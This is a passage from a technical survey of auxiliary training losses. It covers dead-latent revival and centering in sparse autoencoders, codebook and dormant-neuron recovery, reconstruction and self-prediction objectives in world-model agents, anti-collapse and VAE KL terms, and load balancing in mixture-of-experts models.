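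AuxK gives gradient only to latents with positive scores, such as outranked ones, yet it hardly sped up their revival in these experiments. Its benefit was to prevent new deaths. When the bar for the top $k$ drops, the same downward pressure pushes some positive latents below zero, where they get stuck. At $\gamma = 20$ without AuxK, one latent became always negative for every two outranked ones that revived. With AuxK, outranked latents got enough gradient to stay positive, and almost none were lost this way. But at $\gamma = 30$, there was about one new death per revival with or without AuxK.

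AuxK also did not noticeably speed up the bias, so it couldn't rescue latents that had started out negative, and it helps most at moderate offsets. On a middle layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK and 25% with it. Even at $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero in one artificial run, after about 800,000 steps. In a separate test at the same $\gamma$ with a larger SAE, more than 84% stayed dead at every learning rate except the highest.

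Ghost gradients should in principle reach latents whose scores are always negative, but Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients didn't fix deaths caused by the offset. They suspect the exponential is the cause. At a score of −10, the exponential is about 0.00005, so the gradient is nearly zero too.

### Starting from the mean

If the offset causes latents to die, the simplest remedy is to set $b$ to the mean before training starts, which removes the constant part of every score. This mean-centering cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It requires no revival loss or other change to the objective, and it adds no computation at run time.

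The latents were also more useful. On artificial data, the average match between each true feature and its closest latent, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well:

| Number of latents | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
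| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Its live latents were also more likely to respond to a coherent group of inputs.

Centering doesn't always prevent dead latents. The mean can be a bad estimate of the center when a few tokens have enormous activations. In ModernBERT, a language model, subtracting the mean raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median, which resists outliers, reduced it to zero. Centering was also not enough for Evo1, a genome model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance. Latents that don't line up with those directions are never in the top $k$, and 73% were dead at the start even after centering. Equalizing the variance across directions fixed this. A strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents during training. In one centered SAE that started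 with no dead latents, the largest L1 coefficient killed about 80% of the latents.

The offset probably isn't the main cause in every language model either. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on all the language models they tried, but most of these SAEs had only 8,192 latents, and Gao and colleagues found that the problem grew with the size of the SAE. According to Simon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also centered their activations, which is another reason not to credit AuxK alone for their low final death rate. Some newer recipes deal with the offset indirectly. One, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a chosen rate from the start.

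### Where AuxK works and where a variant took over

AuxK can be very effective at reviving dead latents. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. With 9,216 latents, 64 of them active at a time, an average of 2,713 were dead without AuxK and 38 with it. With 128 active at a time, AuxK reduced the number from 1,296 to 184.

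Search results didn't improve. On the collection used for training, they were about as good as before. Bouchacourt and Brison also made ten comparisons on five other collections. Seven showed no clear difference, and three were worse with AuxK. The largest drop was on medical science questions, where a standard score for ranking quality fell from 39.6 to 33.1. Each average comes from three training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that search had been worse without those 2,675 latents.

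Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend AuxK to latents with negative scores in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, because many inactive latents had negative scores in their SAEs for models that process both images and text. When they removed the ReLU from the auxiliary loss, the dead latents' combined output grew to 7–14 times the size of the error it was supposed to match, and the auxiliary term dominated training. An output that large misses its target by at least six times the target's size, so the squared miss is at least 36 times the squared error. Even a coefficient of 1/32 would leave the auxiliary term larger than the reconstruction loss. Standard AuxK doesn't have this particular problem because its ReLU blocks negative scores.

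Yao and colleagues settled on multiplying negative scores by 0.01 instead of zeroing them. In a small artificial test, this gave latents with always-negative scores a gradient without producing the huge outputs. The test didn't measure how many such latents recover in real training.

In their project, one auxiliary term also caused the failure that another was meant to repair. They added a loss to make the same latents respond to a phrase and to the matching part of an image. When they trained with a strong version of this loss from the start, 3,371 of 8,192 latents went inactive, even with a load-balancing term. Training on reconstruction first prevented this. Only 142 latents were inactive after 6,000 reconstruction steps, and only 56 after the full first stage.

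### Whether revived latents mean anything

AuxK rewards a latent for reconstructing leftover error, whether or not the latent represents a recognizable concept. That error may contain rare concepts that the live latents missed, but it may also contain noise or small inaccuracies in the live latents' reconstruction. Under a common definition, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens counts as alive, whatever it responds to.

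There is very little evidence about which of these the revived latents represent. None of the experiments above examines separately what the revived latents respond to. Simon and colleagues' improvement in biological concepts is the best evidence that having more live latents is useful, but it came from centering, which mostly prevented deaths instead of reversing them. Latents that never died may differ from latents that AuxK revived to fit an error. Anthropic's finding that resampling and ghost gradients didn't lower the loss is discouraging, although its setup had few dead latents to revive.

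*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) offers more indirect evidence. It compares standard SAEs with a design that scores latents by cosine similarity, so that the size of an activation vector doesn't affect the ranking. With AuxK on, at least 99% of latents were alive in both designs and reconstruction was nearly equal. Yet the cosine design did 14.6% better on a test of how well a few latents can identify known concepts. So two SAEs can have equally full dictionaries of quite different quality. With AuxK off, the designs also had very different death rates on three layers of Qwen3-8B:

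| Layer | Standard SAE | Cosine design |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61% | 41% |
| 18 | 83% | 72% |
| 27 | 78% | 28% |

AuxK had hidden this difference. That is useful for comparing features fairly, but it could also keep an engineer from noticing an underlying problem in a design.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found that at an L0 of 15, many latents fired so rarely that they usually counted as dead despite a revival loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers took this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. A revival loss adapted to the Matryoshka SAEs' nested dictionaries left fewer latents dead and produced a better SAE. This is some evidence that revival can improve features, though it doesn't show that the revived latents themselves became meaningful.

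### Codebooks and dormant neurons

Vector-quantized models have nearly the same problem. They compress images or sound by replacing each internal vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Only the chosen entries get updates, so an entry that starts far from the data may never be used. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020), a music generator from OpenAI, replaces any entry whose average use falls below a threshold with a randomly chosen encoder output from the current batch. This kept use well spread across the 2,048 entries from early in training. Like resampling, this method moves unused units to where there is data without changing the loss.

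Changing the design can also make the resets unnecessary, as centering can for SAEs. In *Finite Scalar Quantization*, Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) dropped the learned codebook and instead rounded each of a few numbers to fixed levels. Their models used nearly all the available codes without resets or auxiliary losses, and generated images of similar quality.

In deep reinforcement learning, units can become nearly inactive because the training targets keep changing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines a neuron as dormant if its average activation is very small compared with the average in its layer. The share of dormant neurons grew during training in agents learning Atari games. It also grew in an image classifier when the labels kept changing, but not when they stayed fixed.

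The ReDo method periodically gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The zeros limit the immediate change in the network's output, and the neurons can then learn new roles. ReDo reduced dormancy and prevented much of the drop in game scores that otherwise occurred when agents made more updates per step of play. The scores are stronger evidence for recycling neurons than a count of live units, because they aren't calculated from the number of active neurons.

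## Reconstruction and prediction terms that shape representations

An agent can keep all its neurons active and still represent its surroundings badly, because the reward gives it too little to learn from. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of steps before reaching it. Until then, the reward carries no information about what walls or doorways look like. Engineers therefore add auxiliary tasks that give feedback at every step, such as reproducing the current image or predicting the next one.

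Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, introduced UNREAL, an early agent of this kind. It added three tasks to A3C:

- Reward prediction: from three recent frames, guess whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from moments with a reward, however rare those are.
- Pixel control: for each cell of a grid laid over the image, learn which actions would change its pixels most.
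- Value replay: practise estimating future reward on stored experience.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c L_{\text{PC}}^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}$$

where $c$ runs over the grid cells. The agent doesn't use the reward predictions or the pixel-control policies to choose its actions. Those two tasks only shape layers that they share with the policy. Over 13 levels of a 3D game, the average score rose from 54% of an expert human's to 87%, and UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps.

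Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a simpler auxiliary task, reconstructing the input image. On three maze levels, agents with this task learned faster at first but finished with lower scores than plain A3C, even after separate tuning for each level. The researchers suspected that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects were rarely in view. For pixel control, *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conjectures that too large a weight could draw an agent towards noisy, flickering places.

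### Pixel error counts area

Suppose a ball determines the reward and covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, or about 0.1% of it. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, leaving the ball out of the reconstruction adds at most 4 to the squared error. If the background moves, and the brightness of each of its 4,092 pixels varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, ignoring that variation adds $4{,}092 \times 0.2^2$, or about 164.

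| What the code captures | Squared error removed |
|---|---|
| The ball | At most 4 |
| 5% of the background's variation | 8 |
| Half of the background's variation | 82 |

A code with room for only the moving background or the ball will reconstruct better if it leaves out the ball. If the background is fixed, the decoder can store it in its own parameters, which leaves the code free for the ball. A large enough code can hold both.

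Benchmarks for distraction often replace the background of a simulated robot with a video. According to *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), the video covers 63% of the pixels in one walking task and 83% in one cheetah-running task.

### Experiments with distractors

The problem matters most for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. DreamerV3, a leading agent of this type, learns its code largely by reconstructing images. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, designed a background to exploit this. It shows one of 2,500 grids of random colours, and the elapsed time and the agent's last action determine which one. The background is therefore intricate and fully predictable, but useless for the task. The table gives average scores on the cheetah task over three training runs:

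| Agent | What shapes its code | Plain background | Predictable distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 | The task itself | 736 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | Image reconstruction | 521 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | Matching images to learned prototypes | 908 | 40 |
| PSP | Reconstruction weighted by relevance to the policy | 712 | 383 |

DreamerV3 reconstructed the coloured grid accurately but not the cheetah, as the area argument predicts. DreamerPro's score fell even further, although it doesn't reconstruct images. Replacing the pixel error is evidently not enough if the new objective is no more closely related to the reward.

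Hutson and colleagues' method, PSP, gives more weight to errors on objects that influence the agent's actions and adds a term that removes information about the last action from the image encoding. Used with ordinary reconstruction, that term raised the score from 158 to 324, so the weighting may contribute less than the table suggests. Learning the encoding from the task doesn't fully protect it either. With an ordinary video behind the cheetah, the scores of DrQv2 and DreamerV3 both fell by about half. On a second task, standing on one leg, the video lowered only DreamerV3's score.

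A more direct fix is to reconstruct only the relevant pixels. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) did this with a mask over the task-relevant objects, and its agents learned faster and scored higher than earlier methods on tasks with distractors. Reconstruction can therefore work well despite distractors if it has the right target, but someone has to know in advance which objects matter. *Segment to Focus* (2026) compared full-image and masked reconstruction in models that infer actions from unlabelled video. The full-image model reproduced the distracting video and the camera shake, while the masked model reproduced the agent sharply and blurred everything else.

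In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested the area argument by shrinking the important objects instead of adding distractors. In one task, they cut the ball to a twelfth of its usual size. Their agent, which replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction term with one based on correlations, did much better than DreamerV3 on five such tasks. The two performed about equally on 20 standard tasks, though the new agent trained 1.59 times as fast as their own version of DreamerV3. They did not test moving backgrounds.

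A low score in these experiments could mean that the input didn't contain the information clearly enough. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) rules this out in an artificial setting. A linear readout could recover a slowly changing signal from the input with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, but the signal was missing from the model's code when the model was trained with a high-variance distractor alongside the signal.

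### Where reconstruction wins

Many of these agents use self-prediction instead of reconstruction, which means the network predicts its own encoding of the next image. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner et al., 2024) compared the two on five small Atari-like games, with 30 training runs per result. When the extra task alone trained the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn any useful features in several games. When the encoder also learned from the game's rewards, self-prediction worked better in three of the five games. Neither extra task did worse than training on rewards alone, so reconstruction doesn't always do harm.

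Their theory, which covers linear networks and a fixed policy, helps explain the difference. A $k$-dimensional code trained on reconstruction keeps the $k$ directions that best explain the next observation. If the reward depends on a direction outside that set, every solution of the combined objective estimates future reward less accurately than is possible with $k$ dimensions. Self-prediction doesn't rule out an exact solution in this way, although the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

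Distractors made the difference between the two tasks less clear. Self-prediction had a small advantage in some games when the image included random noise. When the image instead included two copies of another game, neither task was clearly better, and in several cases the agents learned nothing. This agrees with Hutson and colleagues' finding that predictable distractors are harder than unpredictable ones.

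Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, report that Dreamer, which uses reconstruction, also long outperformed agents without it in Crafter, a survival game. Their own agent predicts codes instead of images and matches Dreamer. In a simple navigation task, by contrast, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) found that predicting codes held up better than predicting observations as noise increased and plans grew longer.

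Some agents use both observation prediction and self-prediction. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes one that predicts the next observation directly from the shared representation but puts a small adapter network between that representation and the self-prediction loss. With the adapter, self-prediction constrains the shared layers less.

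### Collapse in predictive models

Self-prediction has a failure of its own. Let $z_t$ be the code for the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The network minimizes

$$\|f(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

If the encoder gives every image the same code, and the predictor $f$ always outputs that code, the loss is zero and the representation is useless. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) trained a navigation model with nothing to prevent this. Its loss fell to about zero, and planning with it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 85.5% for a model with an anti-collapse term.

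Anti-collapse terms differ in what they require of the codes:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Variance | Each dimension varies by at least a set amount across a batch |
| Covariance | Different dimensions are uncorrelated |
| Distribution matching | All the codes together follow a normal distribution, equally wide in every direction |
| Inverse dynamics | Two successive codes reveal the action taken between them |

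VICReg, a widely used method, combines the first two. Morihira and colleagues use a related loss called Barlow Twins, which compares two descriptions of the same moment, the image's encoding and the model's internal state:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimension $i$ of one description and dimension $j$ of the other. The first sum pushes matching dimensions to correlate, which they can't do if the descriptions are constant. The second sum discourages different dimensions from carrying the same information.

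SIGReg is the distribution-matching method that Boylan and Hokamp used for comparison. It projects the codes onto random directions and pushes each projection towards a normal distribution. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes VICReg as a special case that matches only variances and covariances.

The stronger requirement can conflict with the structure of a task. Suppose only the angle $\theta$ of a rotating arm changes in a scene, and the code is $(\sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta)$. If all angles are equally common, each dimension has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the variance and covariance terms are satisfied. But the codes lie on a circle, while a normal distribution would also put many of them near the centre. SIGReg therefore penalizes this code even though it fully describes the arm's angle. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) makes this objection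 for tasks with few underlying dimensions, and applies the requirement to several low-dimensional projections of the code instead of the whole code.

Boylan and Hokamp's alternative is an inverse-dynamics term. The network has to use two successive codes to identify which of the $N$ actions in the batch was taken. If the encoder collapses, the network gives the same answer for every pair, so its average loss can't fall below $\log N$, or 4.85 for a batch of 128. With this term, success rose from 66% to 79% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 58% to 80% on a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons. Random actions succeeded in 52% of trials in that scene, so the SIGReg model, at 58%, was barely useful there even though its codes hadn't collapsed.

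The inverse-dynamics term did worse than SIGReg on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, reaching 87% against 93%. Successive codes can reveal the action while containing little information about the block, so the term does little to make the encoder track the block. For a similar reason, the term would probably not protect an agent from Hutson and colleagues' coloured grids, which partly reveal the last action.

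None of these terms guarantees a useful code. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) argues that a low training loss can't show whether a model has collapsed, and recommends freezing the encoder and testing whether a linear readout can recover known quantities. In its tests, one network's codes varied in several dimensions, but the readout recovered almost nothing from them.

### Variational autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a different kind of term can empty the code. The encoder gives each dimension of the code a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw. The loss is

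$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution for input $x$. For one dimension, the KL divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. This term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that decoding a random draw from that distribution produces a plausible new example. Unlike the KL penalty on a policy, it compares distributions over codes. In the original theory, $\beta$ is 1 and the KL term belongs to the primary objective.

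The KL divergence is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every input, which makes the code pure noise. The reconstruction error normally prevents this, but a strong decoder may reconstruct the input well without the code. For example, if a decoder writes film reviews one word at a time and half of the reviews are positive, recording a review's tone in the code adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the average KL. It can lower the reconstruction error by at most the same amount, so the code doesn't reduce the total loss of a perfect decoder. Early in training, the decoder hasn't learned to read the code, so using it raises the KL by more than it lowers the reconstruction error. The encoder then stops storing information in the code, which is called posterior collapse.

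KL annealing starts $\beta$ near zero and raises it gradually, so the decoder has time to learn to use the code. The final objective is unchanged, so if an empty code scores better under it, the model can still collapse once $\beta$ is high. Free bits changes the final objective by replacing the KL term with $\max(\lambda, D_{\text{KL}})$, so the first $\lambda$ units of KL add no extra penalty. Morihira and colleagues give DreamerV3's version, which sets $\lambda$ to 1. With that setting, encoding the tone of a review would add no extra penalty.

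Free bits protect the amount of information in the code, whether or not that information is relevant. In an image model, the reconstruction error determines what fills the free allowance, which may well be background. The logged term is also ambiguous because it equals 1 whether the code carries some information or none.

### When the KL weight is tiny

Many image generators use a VAE to compress images into codes and a second model to generate codes. Developers usually train the VAE first, with a KL weight $\beta$ of about $10^{-6}$, and then freeze it. In *GenFirst*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained both models together to make the codes easier to generate, but the codes collapsed at the usual KL weight.

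Their explanation splits the KL divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb E_q[-\log p_0(z)] - H(q)$$

The first part pulls codes towards likely values under the normal distribution $p_0$. The second rewards entropy, which keeps the encoder's distribution from shrinking to a point. The generative model's loss, $-\log p(z)$, also pulls codes strongly towards values that are likely under that model. If all codes and their random spread shrink by a factor of 10, the density that the generative model can assign to them rises tenfold per dimension, and its loss falls by $\log 10$, or 2.3, per dimension. The entropy falls by the same amount, but at a weight of $10^{-6}$ this adds only 0.0000023 to the loss, so further shrinking keeps lowering the total. If the two weights are equal, the two changes cancel.

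Zheng and colleagues scored generated images and reconstructions by their statistical distance from real images, where lower is better:

| Training | Generated images | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| VAE first, then frozen | 36.3 | 0.53 |
| Joint, usual KL weight | 294.9 | 0.70 |
| Joint, entropy preserved, generation emphasized first | 5.1 | 1.26 |

The collapsed model still reconstructed images well, presumably because its decoder could amplify tiny differences between codes. Checking only reconstructions could therefore have missed the failure. The successful run also used a schedule, with a high weight on generation for 500 passes through the data and a lower one for another 140. With constant weights, the reconstruction score was 3.27, so the schedule recovered much of the lost detail. Even with entropy preserved, a second type of generative model scored 92.4 when trained jointly,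 but a new model trained on the resulting frozen codes scored 3.6, against 7.9 with an ordinary VAE.

### Reconstruction and prediction together

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, show how the size of the code affects what reconstruction keeps. They made artificial observations from 2 numbers that respond to actions and 100 numbers that are noise. All 102 vary about equally, so keeping a useful number lowers the reconstruction error no more than keeping a noisy one. Reconstruction recovered the useful pair only when the code was nearly as large as the observation. A predictive objective recovered the pair but lost almost everything else. With a 100-dimensional code, combining the two objectives reconstructed the observations nearly as well as using reconstruction alone, and made the next code almost 50 times easier to predict.

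They then trained autoencoders on videos of robots, with and without a term for predicting the next code, until all reached the same reconstruction error. A video model trained on the more predictable codes made 3% less pixel error on familiar scenes and 14% less on unfamiliar robot set-ups. But the autoencoders with the predictive term needed about 35 times as many updates to reach that reconstruction error. The term also caused a mild collapse, in which 177 dimensions, instead of 388, accounted for 95% of the codes' variance. Predicting the next image instead of the next code barely helped.

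To reduce the conflict, they gave the decoder an earlier frame as an extra input, so the code no longer had to store details that stay the same between frames. Reconstruction error fell by 17–25% at every weight they tried. With a fixed training budget, this decoder and a predictive term together reduced errors by 15–24% on unfamiliar scenes and at the end of long predictions.

### Capacity and relevance

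An auxiliary target seems to do the most harm when the code is small and the target has little to do with the task. The results with artificial observations fit this closely, because reconstruction stopped losing the useful pair once the code was large enough. Voelcker and colleagues' theory includes the same two conditions, a limited number of dimensions and a reward that depends on directions outside them.

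Limited capacity seems to magnify the effect of the auxiliary target, good or bad, rather than being harmful in itself. This would reconcile the finding above with an apparently contradictory one in *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023), where predictive objectives improved and stabilized learning particularly in networks with limited resources. If small capacity were harmful in itself, those networks should have benefited least. The extra term helps a small network choose what to keep when predicting the future requires the same information as the task, but when prediction requires the colours of a background grid, that information displaces information about the cheetah.

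The effect of these terms also depends on how much feedback the task's rewards provide. In Seaquest, which had the rarest rewards of Voelcker and colleagues' five games, an encoder trained only on reconstruction did much better than one trained on reconstruction and rewards together. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found self-prediction crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps retain information when the reward is uninformative. Even a loosely related target can be better than almost no feedback, which may be why reconstruction sped up early learning in Jaderberg and colleagues' mazes before lowering final scores.

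## Load-balancing losses and the specialization of experts

In a mixture-of-experts network, an auxiliary term can affect which parts of the network learn from which data. Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router with one learned vector $r_i$ per expert. For a token with representation $x$, the router computes the scores $x\cdot r_i$, turns them into probabilities $p_i$, and picks the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability.

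Only the chosen experts learn from the token, so early leads tend to grow. The router's own training adds to them. In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the loss $L$ is the average of the experts' separate losses $\ell_i$, weighted by $p_i$. The gradient for expert $i$'s score is then

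$$p_i(\ell_i - L)$$

Training raises the score of any expert that does better than the average, in proportion to its current probability. If two equally good experts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the first expert's score rises three times as fast.

### Two reasons to balance the load

Engineers want balance partly so that every expert learns. An expert that rarely gets tokens stays undertrained, and its parameters are wasted, much like a dead latent in an SAE. They also want it for speed, because large models spread their experts over many devices, and a layer can't finish until the busiest device does. If four experts each have their own device and one expert gets 70% of the tokens, its device has 2.8 times its fair share of the work while the other three wait.

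Learning and speed require different kinds of balance. An expert needs enough tokens over the whole training run to learn, but it can sit idle during a batch of poetry without harm. Speed requires an even load at every step.

The standard load-balancing loss serves both aims. For a batch of tokens and $N$ experts, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for that expert. With four experts, and assuming that $f_i$ and $P_i$ are equal, the loss is:

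| Shares of the four experts | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 4 × 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) | 2.08 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 | 4 |

The share $f_i$ is a count, so it has no gradient, and training can lower the loss only through $P_i$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $P_i$ is $Nf_i$. In the second row, this gradient is 2.8 for the busy expert and 0.4 for each of the others, so training lowers the busy expert's probability.

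This loss measures balance imperfectly. Suppose $K=1$ and the router gives one expert 28% of its probability on every token and the other three 24% each. That expert then gets every token, but the loss is only $4 \times 0.28 = 1.12$. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also notes cases where the loss fails to push towards balanced use.

### When a batch is mostly about one subject

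A larger coefficient makes the traffic more even, but *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that this can harm the main task when the balancing gradient conflicts with specialization. Suppose four experts specialize in code, mathematics, law and fiction. If a batch is 70% code and 10% each of the others, perfect specialization gives the shares in the second row of the table and a loss of 2.08. To reduce the loss to 1, the router has to send 64% of the code tokens to the other three experts. Code then makes up 60% of the law expert's training tokens. Over a larger batch with equal amounts of all four subjects, the same specialized router would have a loss of 1, and the balancing loss would not push it to change.

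This conflict is common because of how training code divides its work. Each device processes a micro-batch of only a few texts, which often come from one subject. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2025) found that most open-source training libraries computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. The router therefore had to spread almost every text evenly over all the experts.

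Their remedy is to count the tokens sent to each expert across all devices before computing the loss. This requires the devices to exchange only one number per expert. If the devices can't process the full batch at once, the code keeps a running count until they have. The table compares narrow and wide balancing, with model sizes given as total parameters:

| Model and training data | Texts balanced together | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Perplexity |
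|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.17 → 8.04 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 7.35 → 7.20 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.78 → 5.60 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 → 128 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell by 1.4–3% in these comparisons. The benchmark scores are noisier. In the second row's setting, for example, balancing over 128 texts gave 28.8 on GSM8K, higher than the 25.4 with 512. Balancing over eight texts instead of two improved perplexity more than activating six experts per token instead of four, which needed 50% more computation in the experts.

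A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's share, which could have explained the gains. To test this, Qiu and colleagues estimated the shares from a random sample of the full batch with only as many tokens as one micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the full batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so the gains came from the variety of the texts rather than the number of tokens.

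With narrow balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and the pattern was similar across subjects. With wide balancing, many experts handled over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code. How tokens are routed doesn't by itself prove that the experts do different things, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate specialization more rigorously.

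Reducing the loss's coefficient barely improved perplexity. With micro-batches of four texts, cutting the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it further to 0.001 gave 8.159. The side effect came mainly from measuring balance within each micro-batch rather than from the size of the coefficient.

The effect was also hard to undo. After 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing and 7.199 with wide balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to wide after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, so narrow balancing in the first tenth of training lost nearly half of the possible gain. Routing seems to become fixed early. Switching from wide to narrow at the halfway point gave 7.373, which wiped out nearly all the benefit.

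Wide balancing slows training somewhat, because individual devices can still be overloaded. Each training step of the 43-billion-parameter model took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. When Qiu and colleagues added the micro-batch loss back at 1% of the wide loss's weight, the step time fell to 1.59 seconds, recovering about half of the lost speed, and perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Balancing with biases

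Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) balance the load without an auxiliary loss in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They give each expert a bias $b_i$ and let the router choose the experts with the highest $s_i+b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score. After each batch, the code lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, and the layer still weights their outputs by $s_i$.

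Suppose a token's score is 0.60 for a busy expert and 0.58 for a quiet one. The gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so if nothing else changes, the token goes to the quiet expert after about ten batches. This happens without any gradient pushing the scores themselves towards equality.

Wang and colleagues compared balancing the load with biases to balancing it with an auxiliary loss. In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 9.50 with biases and 9.56 with the loss, and the busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 4% instead of 72%. A 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. They attribute the better predictions to the absence of interfering gradients from the auxiliary loss.

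But their auxiliary loss balanced each text separately, while the biases responded to whole batches. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) separates these two differences by comparing validation losses:

| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss on each text | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Auxiliary loss on the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Biases, updated from the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

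The auxiliary loss did as well as the biases once it covered the whole batch. Tests by Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the breadth of the balancing is the main cause. Biases based on micro-batches gave a perplexity of 8.521, compared with 8.080 for the full batch. Forcing balance within one subject does harm even without a loss term, because code tokens still go to experts that would otherwise learn something else.

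DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and each of its mixture-of-experts layers routes each token to eight of 256 experts. DeepSeek balanced the load by adjusting a bias for each expert during most of training, then held the biases fixed for the last 500 billion of 14.8 trillion tokens. It also kept an auxiliary loss on each text, with a coefficient of only 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within that text. Specialized experts can still become overloaded when users send many requests about one subject, so DeepSeek runs extra copies of experts when serving the model. This keeps the hardware evenly loaded without changing what the router learns.

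Other models use one approach or the other. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B balances load over the global batch, while Hu and colleagues describe Ling-mini-2.0 as using biases.

A third approach guarantees balance by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens, but in language models this can leak information about later text. Whether an expert selects a token depends partly on which later tokens compete for the same places. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two per token on average, could leak about 50 bits per token this way, more than enough to identify the next token. The model could then lower its training loss using information it won't have when it generates text.

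### Further losses to restore specialization

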